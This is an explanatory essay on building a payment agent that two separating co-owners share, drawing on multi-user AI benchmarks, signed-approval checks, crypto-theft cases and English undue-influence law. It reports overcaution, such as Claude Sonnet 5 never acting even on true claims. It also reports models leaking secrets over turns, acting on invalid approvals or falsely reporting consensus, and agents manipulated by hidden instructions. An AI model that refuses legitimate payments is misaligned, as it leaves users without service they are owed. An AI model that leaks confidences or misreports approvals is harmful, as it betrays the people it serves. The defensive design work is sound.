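Conflict between users made the models less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol's execution accuracy was 94.2% when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they weren't, so its failure rate more than doubled. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%. A reply can fail by running over its word limit, so the 86.8% figure doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol would get 13% of disputed payments wrong. The F1 score is more relevant to Maya and Tom, and three of the four models did very well on it.

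They might not keep doing well after an upgrade, though. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 on choosing requests, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, GPT-5.4 scored 74.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.9. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and the stronger models released since then may well do better still. But a couple whose agent moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 could have found it much worse at deciding whose instructions to follow, even though their rule table hadn't changed.

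Models also became worse at protecting private information as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. This matters to a couple in a dispute because both may confide in the agent. If Maya tells it that she would settle for £15,000, Tom has months to try to make it reveal that figure. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever leaked anything, but it served authorised users poorly, and an agent that cautious might also refuse to pay for the boiler.

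The meeting task most resembles collecting approvals, because every required person counts equally and the model must notice who hasn't answered. It was also the hardest task, and even the best model failed about one time in five. Yang and colleagues also tested four older models with a single organiser speaking for everybody, keeping the people and their diaries the same. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, so the main difficulty was keeping track of separate people. Llama 3 70B, an old model, announced that everyone agreed on a time after one person had said it clashed. An agent that made the same mistake with a payment would record an approval that Maya never gave. The exact rates are less certain, because success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played the users.

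### Does it help to spell out the rule?

Yang and colleagues tested whether the same four older models would do better if told more clearly who has authority. They added a verified list of the users' identities and ranks, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Execution accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the other two, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

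In another test, the person with the most junior job title had the highest authority, and the models were told that authority came from owning the task. Three models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it still deferred somewhat to seniority. A model with that habit might also defer to whichever partner earns more or writes with more confidence, though nobody has tested this.

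None of the three tasks in Muses-Bench involves property that equals own jointly. Rank settles every conflict in the first task, and a list does in the second. The meeting task treats people as equals, but they all want to meet, and nobody loses money if the meeting goes ahead. A model could therefore get full marks without facing two people who have the same rights over the same £60,000 and want opposite things. Yang and colleagues don't recommend ranking people by seniority in real use. They would base authority on an explicit policy about ownership, delegation and consent, and check it outside the model.

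### Moving the rule into code

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built a system that does some of that checking. It surrounds the model with four components:

1. A gatekeeper, written in ordinary code, looks up what each user may see and do before the model runs.
2. A mediator, which is a call to the model, plans how to answer each user, but can't change the permissions.
3. Separate workers, also calls to the model, write the replies. Each deals with one user and doesn't see the others' conversations.
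4. A compliance checker, again in ordinary code, inspects every reply and replaces any that contains a secret the user may not see.

Fan and colleagues tested it with four models on the first two Muses-Bench tasks. All four had perfect privacy scores, and their utility scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.28 to 0.39. DeepSeek V4 Pro's utility rose from 0.60 to 0.99. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and fairly old model, improved most at following instructions, with accuracy rising from 42% to 91% when requests were compatible. DeepSeek V4 Pro had less room to improve, and went from 87% to 97% on conflicting requests.

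The perfect privacy score is less impressive than it looks because the checker removes almost exactly what the benchmark measures. The checker searches each reply for a list of secret strings, and the benchmark counts a leak when one of those strings appears. If a worker revealed a salary in other words, neither would catch it. Separating the conversations wasn't enough, since DeepSeek's workers still leaked secrets before the checker ran, with a privacy score of 0.93.

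This approach should work better for payments than for secrets. There are many ways to hint at a salary, but a payment request has an exact amount and account number, and a program can compare both with what people approved. The gate must separately check that the approvals are genuine.

However, Harness-MU in its current form can't apply Maya and Tom's rule. Its central formula requires the agent to satisfy every core goal of every user with the highest rank. If the couple rank equally, the agent must satisfy both "pay the builder" and "don't pay the builder", which is impossible. If Tom ranks higher, Maya has no veto. The developer would have to replace the ranking with an approval rule, which the same kind of code could enforce.

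### Who can make a payment happen

A rule in code is still no use if there is a way around it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check, which is to pick an outcome and list the smallest groups of participants, human or AI, who can bring it about. The paper illustrates this with three versions of a bank that owes a client compensation. In the first, the case handler has no access to payments, so no group can pay the client. In the second, the handler can pay alone. In the third, the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve one, so paying the client takes both of them.

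Chen and colleagues then count the minimum number of participants each outcome needs and average the results. They applied the method to three AI coding tools in 13 configurations, but not to any payment systems. Their list of 599 outcomes included deleting a file and reading a password.

In the mode of OpenAI's Codex that asks for approval, 597 of the 599 outcomes were possible. The agent could bring about 318 alone and needed the user's approval for 279, so the average number of parties needed was (318 + 2 × 279) ÷ 597, or about 1.47. With full access, the agent could bring about all 599 alone. Full access added only two possible outcomes, and the main change was that the agent no longer needed the user's approval.

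OpenCode, another tool, has a planning mode that stops its main agent from editing files in the usual way. The agent could still make the same changes by running commands, so planning mode allowed the same 537 outcomes as the other mode, all without anyone's approval.

Maya could use the method on the savings account. If Tom can still log in to the bank himself, the smallest group that can pay his builder is Tom alone, whatever rule the agent follows. The method helps the couple mainly by making them look for every way the money could be moved.

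The average alone can mislead the couple. Codex also has a mode in which a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's requests, and this mode scores the same 1.47. Having two participants helps the couple only if those participants are the two co-owners.

### The agent as judge

So far, the agent has only had to follow a rule. Some designers may want it to weigh the two claims and decide. If it reads last spring's agreement and sees that Maya has already taken her £20,000, it could release Tom's money in minutes, whereas a rule that requires both approvals would make him wait for hers. An agent that decides between claims can also allow for things that nobody thought of when they wrote the rule table.

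People have reasons to mislead an AI that decides between them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns what each of several people wants by watching what they do, then acts for the group, for example by maximising the sum of their benefits. Honesty helps both sides when the robot serves one person, but when it serves several, each wants the robot to favour him or her and may gain by acting out false preferences.

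Fickinger and colleagues simulated a robot that learned from the routes two people took on a small grid. The second person did best by taking the route he or she really preferred when their tastes were similar. When their tastes differed sharply, a different route worked better because it shifted the robot's later behaviour in that person's favour, though it gave up some immediate benefit.

Suppose Maya and Tom share some money, and their agent settles disputes by paying Tom the average of what the two of them ask for. Tom wants £20,000 and Maya wants him to have nothing, so he would get £10,000 if both answered honestly. If he asks for £40,000 instead, he gets the £20,000 he wanted. An agent that also considered his reasons would give him an incentive to invent them.

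A theorem Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 shows how general the problem is. Fickinger and colleagues apply it to cases where the robot's later actions matter much more to people than what they do while it is learning. If the robot's method involves no chance, each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if one person decides everything or only two outcomes are possible. A more intelligent agent would face the same limit, because it comes from people's incentives.

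In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found a way around the theorem in a special setting. People do some work for their own benefit before the robot acts, and they reveal what they want through choices that have real consequences for them. The paper's method makes honesty everyone's best strategy in this setting. Tom's messages to the agent have no such consequences, so he loses nothing by writing that the builder will walk away tomorrow.

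A more basic objection to adding up benefits is that it ignores who owns what. If Tom would benefit more from spending the money on his renovation than Maya would from keeping it in a savings account, adding up benefits would justify paying for the renovation, even out of her half.

### The agent as rule-follower

Alternatively, the agent can collect approvals and apply a rule that the couple set beforehand. Tom then has nothing to gain by arguing with the agent. A request for a single approval also fits the theorem's exception, because it has only two outcomes, in which the payment either goes through or doesn't. If Maya doesn't want the payment to go through, her best choice is to refuse, whatever Tom does. This holds only for a payment taken by itself. If she can trade her approval for the car, there are more than two outcomes, and she has a reason to refuse payments she doesn't mind.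 An honest refusal also doesn't show that she has a right to the money.

Fixed rules also handle emergencies and plain fraud badly. Suppose a pipe bursts while Maya is on a long flight, and the plumber wants £3,000. The payment is above the household limit, so the agent waits for her approval while the kitchen floods. Or suppose both owners approve a roofer's invoice, and the agent notices that the account number changed yesterday and belongs to somebody else. An agent that only follows the rule would still send the thief the money, because the rule's conditions are met.

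The two cases need different remedies. For fraud, the agent can hold a suspicious payment until both people have looked at it again, as a checking agent does in a company. The couple should limit how long a hold can last so that the agent doesn't gain a veto of its own.

For emergencies, the agent would have to use its judgment to release money, which is much more dangerous. Tom could describe almost any bill as urgent, and the agent can't inspect the kitchen to check. The couple could instead add a line to the rule table that lets either of them spend up to £3,000 once every three months with a plumber or electrician they have both approved, so the agent never has to decide what counts as an emergency. Tom could still abuse this rule by spending £3,000 on unnecessary plumbing, but he couldn't use it to pay his builder.

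If Tom is entitled to his £20,000 and Maya refuses out of anger, a rule-following agent will wrongly withhold money that a judge with all the evidence would award him. That error is worth accepting for large sums, because the agent can't order both sides to produce their evidence, as a court or an arbitrator can.

The couple could still let the agent settle small disputes, say up to £500, by reading their written agreements. If both approve this in advance, the agent's decision is part of the rule they agreed to, and a bad decision costs neither of them much.

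## Checking that an approval is authentic and covers this transfer

Whichever rule Maya and Tom choose, the payment gate can apply it only to the records it receives. If Tom types "Maya's fine with it", that is a record of what Tom typed. Before it releases a payment, the gate has to check seven things:

1. Each approval comes from the person it names. In practice, Maya signs with a cryptographic key that only she holds.
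2. Each person counts once. If Tom has one key on his phone and another on his laptop, both belong to him, so the gate needs a list that matches keys to people.
3. The approval names this payee, this amount and this purpose.
4. It has not expired.
5. The approver has not withdrawn it.
6. No earlier payment has used it.
7. The people who approved are enough under the rule now in force.

The gate can verify that both people signed the same description of a transfer's purpose, but not that the description is true. The description is still worth recording because, if Tom wrote "roof repairs, shared house" and the builder went to his flat, Maya has written proof of what she agreed to.

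### The checks as a formula

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, put most of these checks into one formula. They call the bundle of signed approvals that accompanies a request a proof, written π:

Verify(π) = 1 if Bind(π) and Fresh(π) and Q ⊆ S(π) for some Q in 𝒬; otherwise 0

Bind(π) is true if the signatures cover this exact action and its details, and Fresh(π) is true if they are within their time limits. S(π) is the set of different people whose signatures are genuine, so two signatures from Tom add only one person. 𝒬 is the approval rule, a list of the groups whose approval is enough. Maya and Tom's list is {Maya}, {Tom} for household bills and {Maya, Tom} for larger payments. The last condition holds if everyone in at least one listed group has signed.

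The formula doesn't account for withdrawn approvals. If Maya approved a payment at noon and changed her mind at one, her signature would still be genuine and in date, so the gate would let the payment through. The simplest remedy is for S(π) to exclude anyone who has withdrawn approval. The gate then needs its own record of withdrawals, because withdrawing approval doesn't change the signature.

### The authority cut

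Zhu and colleagues also define the *authority cut*, the smallest number of approvers a thief must compromise to get a false request through the gate:

authority cut = the smallest |Q| among the groups Q in 𝒬

Here |Q| is the number of people in the group. The cut is one if either Maya or Tom can approve, and two if both must approve or if the rule is 2-of-3.

These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that each person controls their own key, nobody can forge or share one, and honest people never sign false claims. If Maya's old phone still holds a working key and is in Tom's kitchen drawer, Tom could satisfy their 2-of-2 rule alone, so its cut is one.

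The cut also assumes an outsider who starts with no approvals. Tom already has his own, so it makes more sense to count how many others he needs.

| Rule | Authority cut | Whose approval Tom still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Either Maya or Tom | 1 | Nobody's |
| Both Maya and Tom | 2 | Maya's |
| 2-of-3 with the agent | 2 | Maya's or the agent's |
| One from each side, with deputies | 2 | Maya's or her sister's |

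Three of the four rules have the same authority cut but protect Maya to very different degrees. Tom can bypass her by fooling software if the agent is the third signer, whereas with deputies he would have to fool her sister, whom Maya chose.

### What the models did with invalid proofs

Zhu and colleagues tested whether models would detect a bad approval without a separate gate. They gave four models made-up tasks, such as paying an expense claim. In one part of the study, each model received 240 requests in which the claim was false and the proof was invalid. The model could request the payment, do something safer such as seek confirmation, or do nothing.

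Meta's Llama 4 Maverick requested the protected action in 54.2% of these trials, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The gate blocked every request, as expected, because its code is designed to reject every invalid proof. A test that looked only at completed payments would have missed how often the gate had to block a request.

The gate had refused 257 requests. For each one, the researchers gave the model an up-to-date and accurate account of the situation, and it always chose the safer course. A refusal message for Maya and Tom's agent should therefore identify what is missing, for example "Maya has not approved", so that the agent asks her instead of trying again.

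Models can react only to defects that appear in the text they read. They may notice an old date or a wrong name, but they can't detect a forged signature from a line of text describing it. Zhu and colleagues tested ten kinds of defect separately, and only the reuse of an out-of-date proof made at least three of the four models much more cautious.

Labels about who sent a claim affected the models inconsistently. In a test of three models, Llama acted on 98.3% of false claims, both when they were unsigned and when a label said the sender's identity was verified. Nemotron acted on 50% of unsigned false claims, none with the identity label, and 83.3% when the label contained irrelevant details. Claude never acted in this test, even when the claim was true, so an agent that behaved this way would protect Maya from false claims but would also never pay for the boiler.

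Passing approvals along in messages adds another weakness. When other agents could rewrite a message in transit, GPT-5.4's rate of wrongful actions differed by 33 percentage points between two message routes in one setting. The gate should take Maya's approval directly from her device so that no agent can paraphrase it.

### Why a valid proof can support a false claim

A signature is evidence that someone endorsed a statement, but the gate usually cannot verify that the statement is true. Suppose the builder says that the first stage of the work is finished, and Maya and Tom both sign a payment for it. The payment passes every check even if he has not started.

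Zhu and colleagues confirmed this with Llama. No false request went through when the number of compromised signers was below the authority cut, and every false request did when the number reached it. The researchers used only Llama because the other models failed the behavioural checks for taking part, so the result illustrates how the gate works but is weak evidence about models in general.

A claim that was true when someone approved a transfer can also become false later. If Maya approves a deposit on Monday and the builder abandons the job on Tuesday, her approval is still in date on Wednesday. A valid signature may also do harm by making a false claim more convincing. In an earlier experiment, a signed delegation of authority made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 points more likely to choose the protected action when the claim was false. The increase was about the same when the claim was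 true, so the signature made the models more trusting but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

Zhu and colleagues suggest combining signatures with an independent check of the facts, though they did not test this. For the builder, the check could be a photograph of the finished work or a visit by someone the couple both trust. The gate should not perform either check itself, but it can block payment until somebody records the result.

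### Dynamic linking

European payment law already requires one of the seven checks, known as *dynamic linking*. Each code that a customer uses to approve a payment must be tied to one amount and one payee, so a thief who steals the code for a £20 purchase cannot use it to approve a £2,000 transfer.

*Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a European Union regulation, requires the bank or payment firm to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either makes it invalid. The firm must also protect the information that the payer sees from tampering, from the moment it creates the code until the payer uses it. The European Banking Authority explains that these requirements apply to remote electronic payments.

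These rules would stop Tom from getting Maya's approval for £2,000 and then changing the amount to £20,000. They don't cover the purpose of a payment. They are also looser for a batch of payments, where the code has to match the total and the list of payees, but the wording does not require it to match each payee's share. If Maya approved a batch of £20,900, with £20,000 for the plumber's new heating system and £900 for the builder, a code that met only this rule would also fit a batch with the two sums swapped. A gate that lets the couple approve a month's bills as one list should therefore tie the approval to each payee's amount.

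Dynamic linking can't record two co-owners' consent by itself, because the regulation refers throughout to one payer. A bank could run the procedure twice, once with Maya and once with Tom, and pay only when both codes match the same transfer. Open Banking, which sets technical standards for outside firms' access to UK accounts, provides for something similar. Under its guidelines, such a firm can set up a payment that several people must authorise, and the guidelines expressly include consumers. The firm's app must show what the bank reports back. Open Banking says this may include how many authorisations the payment needs and their status. An early version of its *Payment Initiation API Specification* has a field for the total number required.

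This is the closest existing fit for Maya and Tom, because the bank itself would wait for both of them to approve. But the bank has to offer it on their account. If their mandate is either-to-sign, the bank would presumably require only one approval. If it is both-to-sign, they may not have online access, because some banks remove it from those accounts.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

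Google has donated its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure logins. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed records. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the firms that handle the money.

A completed payment mandate must contain the payee, the amount, the card or other means of payment, and a digital fingerprint of the shop's checkout. An expiry time is optional. If the shop changes the basket, the fingerprint no longer matches, so the mandate ties the payment to a purpose more tightly than dynamic linking does, at least where the purpose is a basket of goods.

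A user who is present sees the final purchase and signs it on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary software with no AI model. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs a set of limits, such as a list of payees and a maximum price, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The firms that receive both records check the purchase against the limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop attackers from manipulating a model with hidden instructions, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

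The limits have to be exact to be useful. The same documentation defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. Software that read this as dollars would allow a hundred times as much as software that read it as cents.

AP2's standard records have no place for a second owner. Having Maya and Tom each sign an ordinary mandate wouldn't help, because Tom's would be enough to pay on its own. However, developers can define new kinds of limit, so somebody could add one that makes a mandate valid only with Maya's signature. A firm that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed, so a shop that doesn't recognise this one would refuse the payment. That protects Maya but also blocks legitimate purchases until enough firms support the new limit.

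The larger problem is that Tom signs the mandate. If the limit protecting Maya exists only there, he can use another agent and sign a mandate without it. The firm that supplies the card details or releases the funds therefore has to require both signatures, whatever Tom's mandate contains. Bank transfers, which Tom would probably use to pay a builder £20,000, were still on AP2's list of planned additions.

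### Bybit: three signers and one false screen

The Bybit theft of 21 February 2025 cost the exchange about $1.5 billion and was the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recounts that Bybit's signers thought they were approving a routine transaction, but the one they signed replaced the wallet's program with one the thieves controlled.

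The Safe wallet robbed in the Bybit hack required three signatures, and the three it received were genuine. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the attackers had got into a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions. The page worked normally for everyone else. Although the wallet required three signatures, the thieves needed to compromise only one page because all three signers relied on it.

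The signers might have noticed the difference on the separate devices that held their keys. Some of these devices display a transaction's details, while others make the user sign without seeing them. Even the details would have been hard to interpret, because the main warning sign was a technical code for the type of operation. Rivas and colleagues point out that Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same code that January. They still fault the signers for trusting the web page, but a design that depends on people spotting one unfamiliar code will fail sooner or later.

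A payment gate must show approvers the transfer it will carry out, on a screen that the person or agent making the request can't alter. For Maya, the gate should build the approval screen from the payment order. For large sums, it could also send the payee and amount to a second device. Trail of Bits recommends checking transactions on a separate computer for the same reason, although it says that parts of its account of Bybit's arrangements are extrapolation.

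A gate that handles only a few kinds of request is also easier to supervise. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit needed a wallet that could do little more than transfer money, because people can read and understand a transfer. Maya and Tom's gate needs to handle payments and changes to the rule table. These should look different enough on screen that neither Maya nor Tom could mistake one for the other.

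Safe has since added a check that a signature matches the transaction submitted with it. This fixes one weakness, but it can't help an approver whose screen shows a different transaction from the one they are signing.

### Drift: approvals that did not expire

The thieves who robbed Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, on 1 April 2026 collected their approvals in advance. Any two of the five members of Drift's security council could make administrative changes that took effect immediately. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reports that the thieves misled two members into signing transactions that would hand over control of the platform. The thieves later used the signed transactions to take control, and withdrew about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes.

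Transactions on Solana, the blockchain that Drift used, normally expire about 90 seconds after signing. The thieves used a feature that lets a signed transaction stay valid indefinitely. The feature has legitimate uses, such as signing on an offline computer. But a signer can't cancel such a transaction alone unless they control the account that keeps it valid.

According to BlockSec, the thieves seem to have had two usable approvals by 23 March. On 27 March, Drift replaced a council member for unrelated reasons, which made those approvals unusable. The thieves had obtained new ones by 30 March. BlockSec suggests that the change may even have helped them, because people expect administrative requests while a council is changing its members.

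Accounts of how the thieves misled the signers differ in emphasis. BlockSec, writing two days after the theft, found that the thieves had manipulated the approval process without compromising the signers' keys. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring from later that month, adds that the thieves had run malicious code on devices. It describes months of preparation, in which people posing as a trading firm met Drift's staff at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Drift attributed the theft to a North Korean group.

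Both accounts support the rule that an approval should expire soon and that the person who gave it should be able to withdraw it without anyone else's consent until the money moves. The gate should also rerun all its checks at the moment of payment and cancel every pending approval when the list of approvers changes. Crowell & Moring also recommends a delay before large payments go out, which gives people time to withdraw their approval.

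This would matter to Maya and Tom even without a North Korean attacker. Suppose that in March, while they were still on good terms, Maya approved £20,000 for a new kitchen in the shared house, but the work never went ahead. If her approval were still valid in December, Tom could use it to pay the same builder. The description would give her a good case in court, but by then the money would be gone.

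If approvals expire too soon, slow replies will make legitimate payments fail. Tom approves his own request at once, so his approval has to last until Maya answers. If she takes eight hours on average and her reply times follow the exponential distribution used earlier, she will take longer than 24 hours about 5% of the time (e^−3). She will take longer than three days about 1 time in 8,000. Late replies would be more common in practice because people are sometimes ill or away, but a three-day limit seems a sensible starting point. If an approval lapses, Tom can renew it with one tap.

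### The finance chief who was not on the call

A video call is no longer good evidence of who is asking for a payment. In February 2024, Hong Kong police described how an employee of a multinational company had sent about HK$200 million, or roughly $25 million, to fraudsters after joining one. The employee had doubted an email about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, but was reassured by seeing what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues on the call. All of them were fakes made with AI. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim.

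A second releaser who joined the same call might well have been fooled too. A stronger arrangement would have required the real finance chief to approve the payment with a key the fraudsters didn't have. Maya and Tom can discuss a payment by video, but the gate should count only signatures from devices they have each registered. If Maya receives an odd request that seems to come from Tom, she should ring him on the number she already has.

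Registration then becomes the weak point. A fraudster or Tom could pretend to be Maya and register a new phone instead of copying her signature. The multisignature operating rules described earlier require a signed message and a video call before a signer changes keys, but the call is now much weaker than the signed message. Maya should confirm a new phone with her old one or with the spare key that only she controls. If she has lost both, someone who knows her should identify her in person. The gate should also remove the old phone immediately, since Tom might know its passcode or have his own fingerprint on it.

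### An approval record for Tom's £20,000

If Tom makes his request on Tuesday 1 December 2026 and Maya refuses it that evening, the gate's record could look like this. The names and numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry | What the gate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Request | No. 0417, for one payment only | No earlier payment has used this number |
| From | Joint savings account ending 4821 | The rule table covers this account |
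| Payee | Harlow Building Ltd, account ending 3306 | It matches the payment order exactly |
| Amount | £20,000.00 | It matches the payment order to the penny |
| Purpose | First payment for renovating Tom's flat | Both people saw the same words |
| Document | Builder's quote of 24 November, with its digital fingerprint | Nobody has changed the file |
| Rule | Rule table version 3, line 2: both must approve | Version 3 is still in force |
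| Expires | Friday 4 December, 09:12 | The time has not passed |
| Tom | Approved on Tuesday at 09:12, key T1 | The signature is genuine, T1 is Tom's key and he has not withdrawn |
| Maya | Refused on Tuesday at 18:40, key M2 | The signature is genuine and M2 is Maya's key |
| Result | Do not pay | S(π) contains only Tom, and the rule needs both |

Each person's signature covers every line from the request number to the expiry time. If the builder changes banks, or Tom rewrites the purpose, the signatures no longer match and the couple have to start a new request. Although Maya has refused, she can still sign an approval before Friday morning. If she does, the gate runs all the checks again and pays the builder once.

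Her refusal and silence would both block the payment, but the record distinguishes them because they may call for different responses. It also names the flat, so Tom couldn't later claim that she had turned down repairs to the shared house. If she did approve, the record would prove that her key had signed these exact details, but it wouldn't show whether Tom had pressured her.

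## Checking that consent is informed and free

Maya's signature on the approval record could be genuine, made on time with her own key, even if she hasn't really agreed to the payment. Tom may have lied about whose roof the builder is mending, or threatened to stop paying the mortgage if she refuses. She may be too ill to understand what the payment means, or she may have tapped "approve" out of habit without reading the request.

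English courts are familiar with this problem from loans secured on family homes. A bank that lends to one partner often needs the other's signature too, but it cannot know what the couple said to each other in private.

### Undue influence

A court can set aside a transaction if one person got another to agree to it through *undue influence*. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), in which Lord Nicholls described two forms. One is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other can occur without a threat, when someone trusted to look after a person's money abuses that trust by putting his own interests first. In both forms, the court asks whether it can fairly treat the agreement as "the expression of a person's free will".

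Ordinary persuasion is allowed. Nicholls thought it natural for a husband to exaggerate a little about the future of his business, but he did not excuse an inaccurate account of the deal itself. Tom may tell Maya that he will be miserable until the flat is finished, but he may not falsely tell her that the money is for her roof.

Someone who alleges undue influence has to prove it. She can usually do so by showing that she trusted the other person with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other person then has to provide one. A gift of nearly everything she owns calls for an explanation, but a birthday present doesn't. A court can examine all this years later with both people in the witness box, whereas a bank or a payment gate has to decide before the money moves.

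### What a bank must do before it relies on a signature

*Etridge* combined eight appeals. In each, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said she had signed under his undue influence. The banks had not pressured anyone, so the House of Lords had to decide when a husband's misconduct should affect the bank's rights.

They built on a 1993 case, *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*. Mr O'Brien had told his wife that the charge on their home was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks. She signed without reading it. His company's overdraft later passed £154,000, but the bank could enforce the charge against her only up to £60,000.

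Under *Etridge*, the law treats a bank as "put on inquiry" whenever one person guarantees another's debts and their relationship isn't commercial. Nicholls called the phrase a misnomer, because the bank doesn't have to inquire into anything. It has to follow a fixed procedure:

1. The bank contacts the wife directly. It tells her that it needs written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her, and that the purpose is to stop her from later disputing that the documents bind her.
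2. She chooses the solicitor. It can be her husband's, but the bank must ask whether she would prefer someone else.
3. The bank sends the solicitor the husband's financial details, including what he owes now and what the new loan is for. If he won't allow this, the loan can't go ahead.
4. If the bank suspects that he has misled or pressured her, it tells her solicitor why.
5. The bank waits for her reply and the solicitor's confirmation before it lends.

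The solicitor meets the wife face to face, without her husband, and explains in plain words what she is signing and what she could lose. He must also tell her that the decision is hers alone, and ask whether she wants to proceed or would rather negotiate, perhaps for a lower limit on what she guarantees. If he thinks the deal is bad for her, he should say so, but he can't normally veto it. He should refuse to act further only if it is glaringly obvious that she is being grievously wronged.

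This procedure corrects false beliefs much better than it relieves pressure. Lord Bingham expected it to remove virtually all the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but only to reduce the risk that he had coerced her. A woman can understand every line of a document and still sign it because she is afraid to refuse. Lord Nicholls considered making solicitors certify that there had been no undue influence, but rejected the idea as intrusive, inconclusive and expensive. He thought the questions would outrage many wives.

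Lawyers for the wives argued that the legal advice was often so perfunctory that the whole system was "a charade". Nicholls responded by setting out the minimum a solicitor must cover. But if the solicitor does the job badly, the confirmation usually still protects the bank, and the wife has to sue the solicitor.

### *Waller-Edwards* and the one-tenth that mattered

A bank has less to do when a couple borrow money together. It can normally assume they both want the loan, unless it knows the money is really for one of them. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) concerned a loan that was partly for both and partly for one.

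Catherine Waller-Edwards owned a mortgage-free home worth about £600,000 and had £150,000 in savings when her relationship with Nicholas Bishop, a builder, began in 2011. She was emotionally vulnerable, and he persuaded her to exchange her home and savings for a house he was building. In 2013 the couple remortgaged that house for £384,000. The bank understood that most of the loan would pay off an existing mortgage and buy another property. It also knew that £39,500, just over a tenth, would clear Bishop's car loan and credit card. The relationship ended, the couple fell behind with the payments, and in 2021 the bank went to court to take the house.

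The trial judge found that Waller-Edwards had signed under Bishop's undue influence, but held that this didn't affect the bank, because a tenth of the money was too little to turn a joint loan into a guarantee. Two appeal courts agreed, looking at the loan as a whole and asking, as a matter of fact and degree, whose purposes it served.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. If a bank can see that more than a trivial part of a couple's loan will pay one partner's debts, it must follow the full *Etridge* procedure. Lady Simler's main reason was that the procedure is all or nothing, so there is little point in measuring degrees of risk to decide whether a bank should follow it. Joint borrowing also doesn't make the part of a loan that benefits only one partner any safer. And a bank's staff can apply a fixed rule to thousands of applications without assessing each couple.

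Simler also criticised the Court of Appeal for asking who had really benefited. A bank can see that Waller-Edwards is taking on someone else's debt and getting nothing for it, but it can't see whether she benefited in other ways, such as by riding in the car.

The bank objected that the rule would burden both lenders and borrowers, since most couples who borrow money are honest with each other and would have to pay for advice they didn't need. Simler replied that the bank had produced no evidence of serious cost or delay, and that the advice was unlikely to add much to the cost of a loan. In its note on the case, *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol*, the law firm Linklaters still expected more work for retail banks. Both may be right. A solicitor's fee is small compared with a £384,000 mortgage, but it would be large compared with most of the payments an agent makes.

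More worryingly, the bank didn't know that Bishop would use £142,000 of the loan to pay his ex-wife under their divorce. Its underwriter testified that the bank would have required independent advice for Waller-Edwards if it had known. A rule that depends on what the lender can see is easy to apply, but a borrower can avoid it by lying about the money's purpose.

### Which payments should trigger extra checks

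These cases are about lenders and don't directly govern a payment out of savings. But Maya and Tom's payment gate is in much the same position as the bank, and it could similarly check whether more than a trivial part of the payment goes to one co-owner, or pays for something that only one of them owns or owes. This is true of the £20,000 for Tom's flat but not of the boiler in the shared house.

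Mixed payments show why the yes-or-no version is better. Suppose the builder sends one invoice for £16,500, with £15,000 for the roof of the shared house and £1,500 for Tom's kitchen. The whole invoice looks like a joint expense, and Maya might well approve it as one. Under the Supreme Court's approach, the £1,500 is enough to trigger the checks. The couple could treat anything up to £100 a month as too trivial to trigger them.

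The gate should rely on Tom's description as little as possible. The address on the invoice and the name on the receiving account are better evidence, although Tom could still ask a friendly builder to put the wrong address. If the gate can't determine who benefits, it should run the checks anyway, since a false alarm usually causes only a short delay.

Simler's reason for rejecting graded steps, that loans secured on homes are nearly all large, doesn't apply to an agent's payments. These might range from £20 to £20,000, and a meeting with a solicitor would be excessive for a £300 sofa. The couple could have two fixed levels, with a fuller request for every one-sided payment and also a human adviser for those above £5,000. If the advice cost £300, that would be 1.5% of Tom's £20,000 but 60% of a £500 payment.

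### Asking each co-owner separately

Most of the *Etridge* steps have a fairly direct equivalent in software.

| What the bank does | What the payment gate could do |
|---|---|
| Contacts the wife directly | Sends the request to Maya's own device, outside any chat that Tom can read |
| Tells her why it wants confirmation | Tells her that the money may be impossible to recover and that Tom could use her approval as evidence |
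| Supplies the husband's financial details | Shows the builder's quote, the balance before and after, and what each of them has already taken; without the quote, the request stops |
| Has a solicitor explain her choices | Offers refusal, a smaller sum or an equal payment to her, beside approval |
| Requires the solicitor's written confirmation | Above £5,000, requires confirmation from an adviser she has chosen |
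| Waits for her reply | Never counts silence as approval |

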